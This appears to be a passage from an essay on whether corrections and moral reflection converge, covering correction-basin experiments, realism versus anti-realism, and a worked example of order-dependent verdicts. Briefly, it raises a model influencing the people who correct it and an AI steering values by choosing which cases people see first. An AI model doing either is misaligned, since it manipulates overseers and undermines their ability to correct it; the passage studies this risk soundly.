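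Experiments have tested parts of the basin argument, mostly on tasks with fixed standards. The retraining and self-grading experiments described earlier support the third premise only for systems with a reliable outside reference.

There is also reason to doubt that current models take up corrections reliably. The graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* mostly kept their old verdicts when the criteria changed. Changing readily isn't enough either, since GPT-4o kept rewriting its own prompt in Stroganov's study without any clear sign that it was fixing errors. A more direct test would start several copies of a model at different distances from a known standard, give them all the same corrections, and measure the width of the basin by finding the distance beyond which they no longer recover. A second version could also let the model influence the people giving the corrections, which is the case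 that worries Dai.

### Would reflection converge?

Even if every change is legitimate and every loop corrects itself, people who start from different values may not reach the same values. Moral realists believe there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. They generally expect careful reflection to bring people closer to agreement, as evidence does in science, and attribute lasting disagreement to bias or missing information. Anti-realists deny there are such facts and expect people to agree only as far as their starting concerns and ways of reasoning overlap. On their view, a perfectly consistent tyrant who valued nothing except other people's suffering would not be making a mistake that reflection could expose.

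Neither prediction is strict enough to decide between realism and anti-realism. A realist can accept that there are moral facts we cannot know, so reflection might never converge, while an anti-realist can expect wide agreement because people have similar bodies and needs.

Some people see signs of convergence in AI. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether "good" is a natural category that capable minds will discover, the researcher known as Davidad argues that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models began to grasp what it means to be good instead of merely mirroring human values. He considers this much more likely if moral ability comes with general ability than if a system can have one without the other, as he had earlier come to believe from the success of game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. But the language models all learned from large, overlapping collections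 of human writing, and they may have inherited any agreement about what is good from that writing. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about minds that start from different values.

A comment on *Legitimate Deliberation* argues the opposite. People's preferences conflict, and so do their views about how to resolve those conflicts. Resolving them in slightly different ways could lead to different final values, and people who held one set would reject the others. Appealing to legitimacy doesn't avoid this, because people also disagree about what is legitimate.

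The result can then depend on the order in which cases are judged, even if nobody makes a mistake in reasoning. Suppose three forums agree that a message at 90 is disrespectful and one at 10 is acceptable. Each forum gives a new message the same verdict as the most similar message it has already judged, or the stricter verdict if two are equally similar. All three judge the same six messages, at 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75, but in different orders.

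| Order of cases | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| 55, 45, 35, 25, 65, 75 | All six are disrespectful |
| 45, 55, 65, 75, 35, 25 | All six are acceptable |
| 25, 75, 35, 65, 45, 55 | 25, 35 and 45 are acceptable; 55, 65 and 75 are disrespectful |

In the top row, the message at 55 is closer to 90 than to 10, so the forum calls it disrespectful. The message at 45 is now closest to the one at 55, so the forum calls it disrespectful too, then does the same at 35, and so on. In the middle row, the forum starts with the message at 45, which is closer to 10 than to 90, so the chain runs in the other direction. Each forum has followed its precedents perfectly and could defend any of its verdicts by pointing to a similar case.

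Path dependence should concern both realists and anti-realists. If there is a correct line, at least two of these forums have missed it, and their own method gives them no reason to keep looking. If there is no correct line, the order of the cases has determined which values the members will live by. An AI system that chooses which cases people consider first would have great influence over the result without saying anything false or pressuring anyone.

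People who reach different end points may also disagree about who is entitled to judge between them. A commenter on Dai's post contrasts descendants who reject our values because they understand more with descendants who spend their lives electrically stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. The commenter suggests judging the first kind by asking someone who understands even more and has the memories of both sides, and judging the second by treating a change as damage if it leaves people much less able to survive without advanced technology. The second test seems too crude, because someone who depends on insulin would fail it, and that is no reason to discount their moral judgement.

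Operators can at least test how much the order of cases affects the verdicts by having separate groups work through the same cases in different random orders, without seeing each other's verdicts. Where the groups agree, the order probably made little difference, though the groups may still share a mistake. Where they disagree, the operators have a reason to keep the decision easy to reverse and to avoid training the next assistant on one group's answer as if it were settled.
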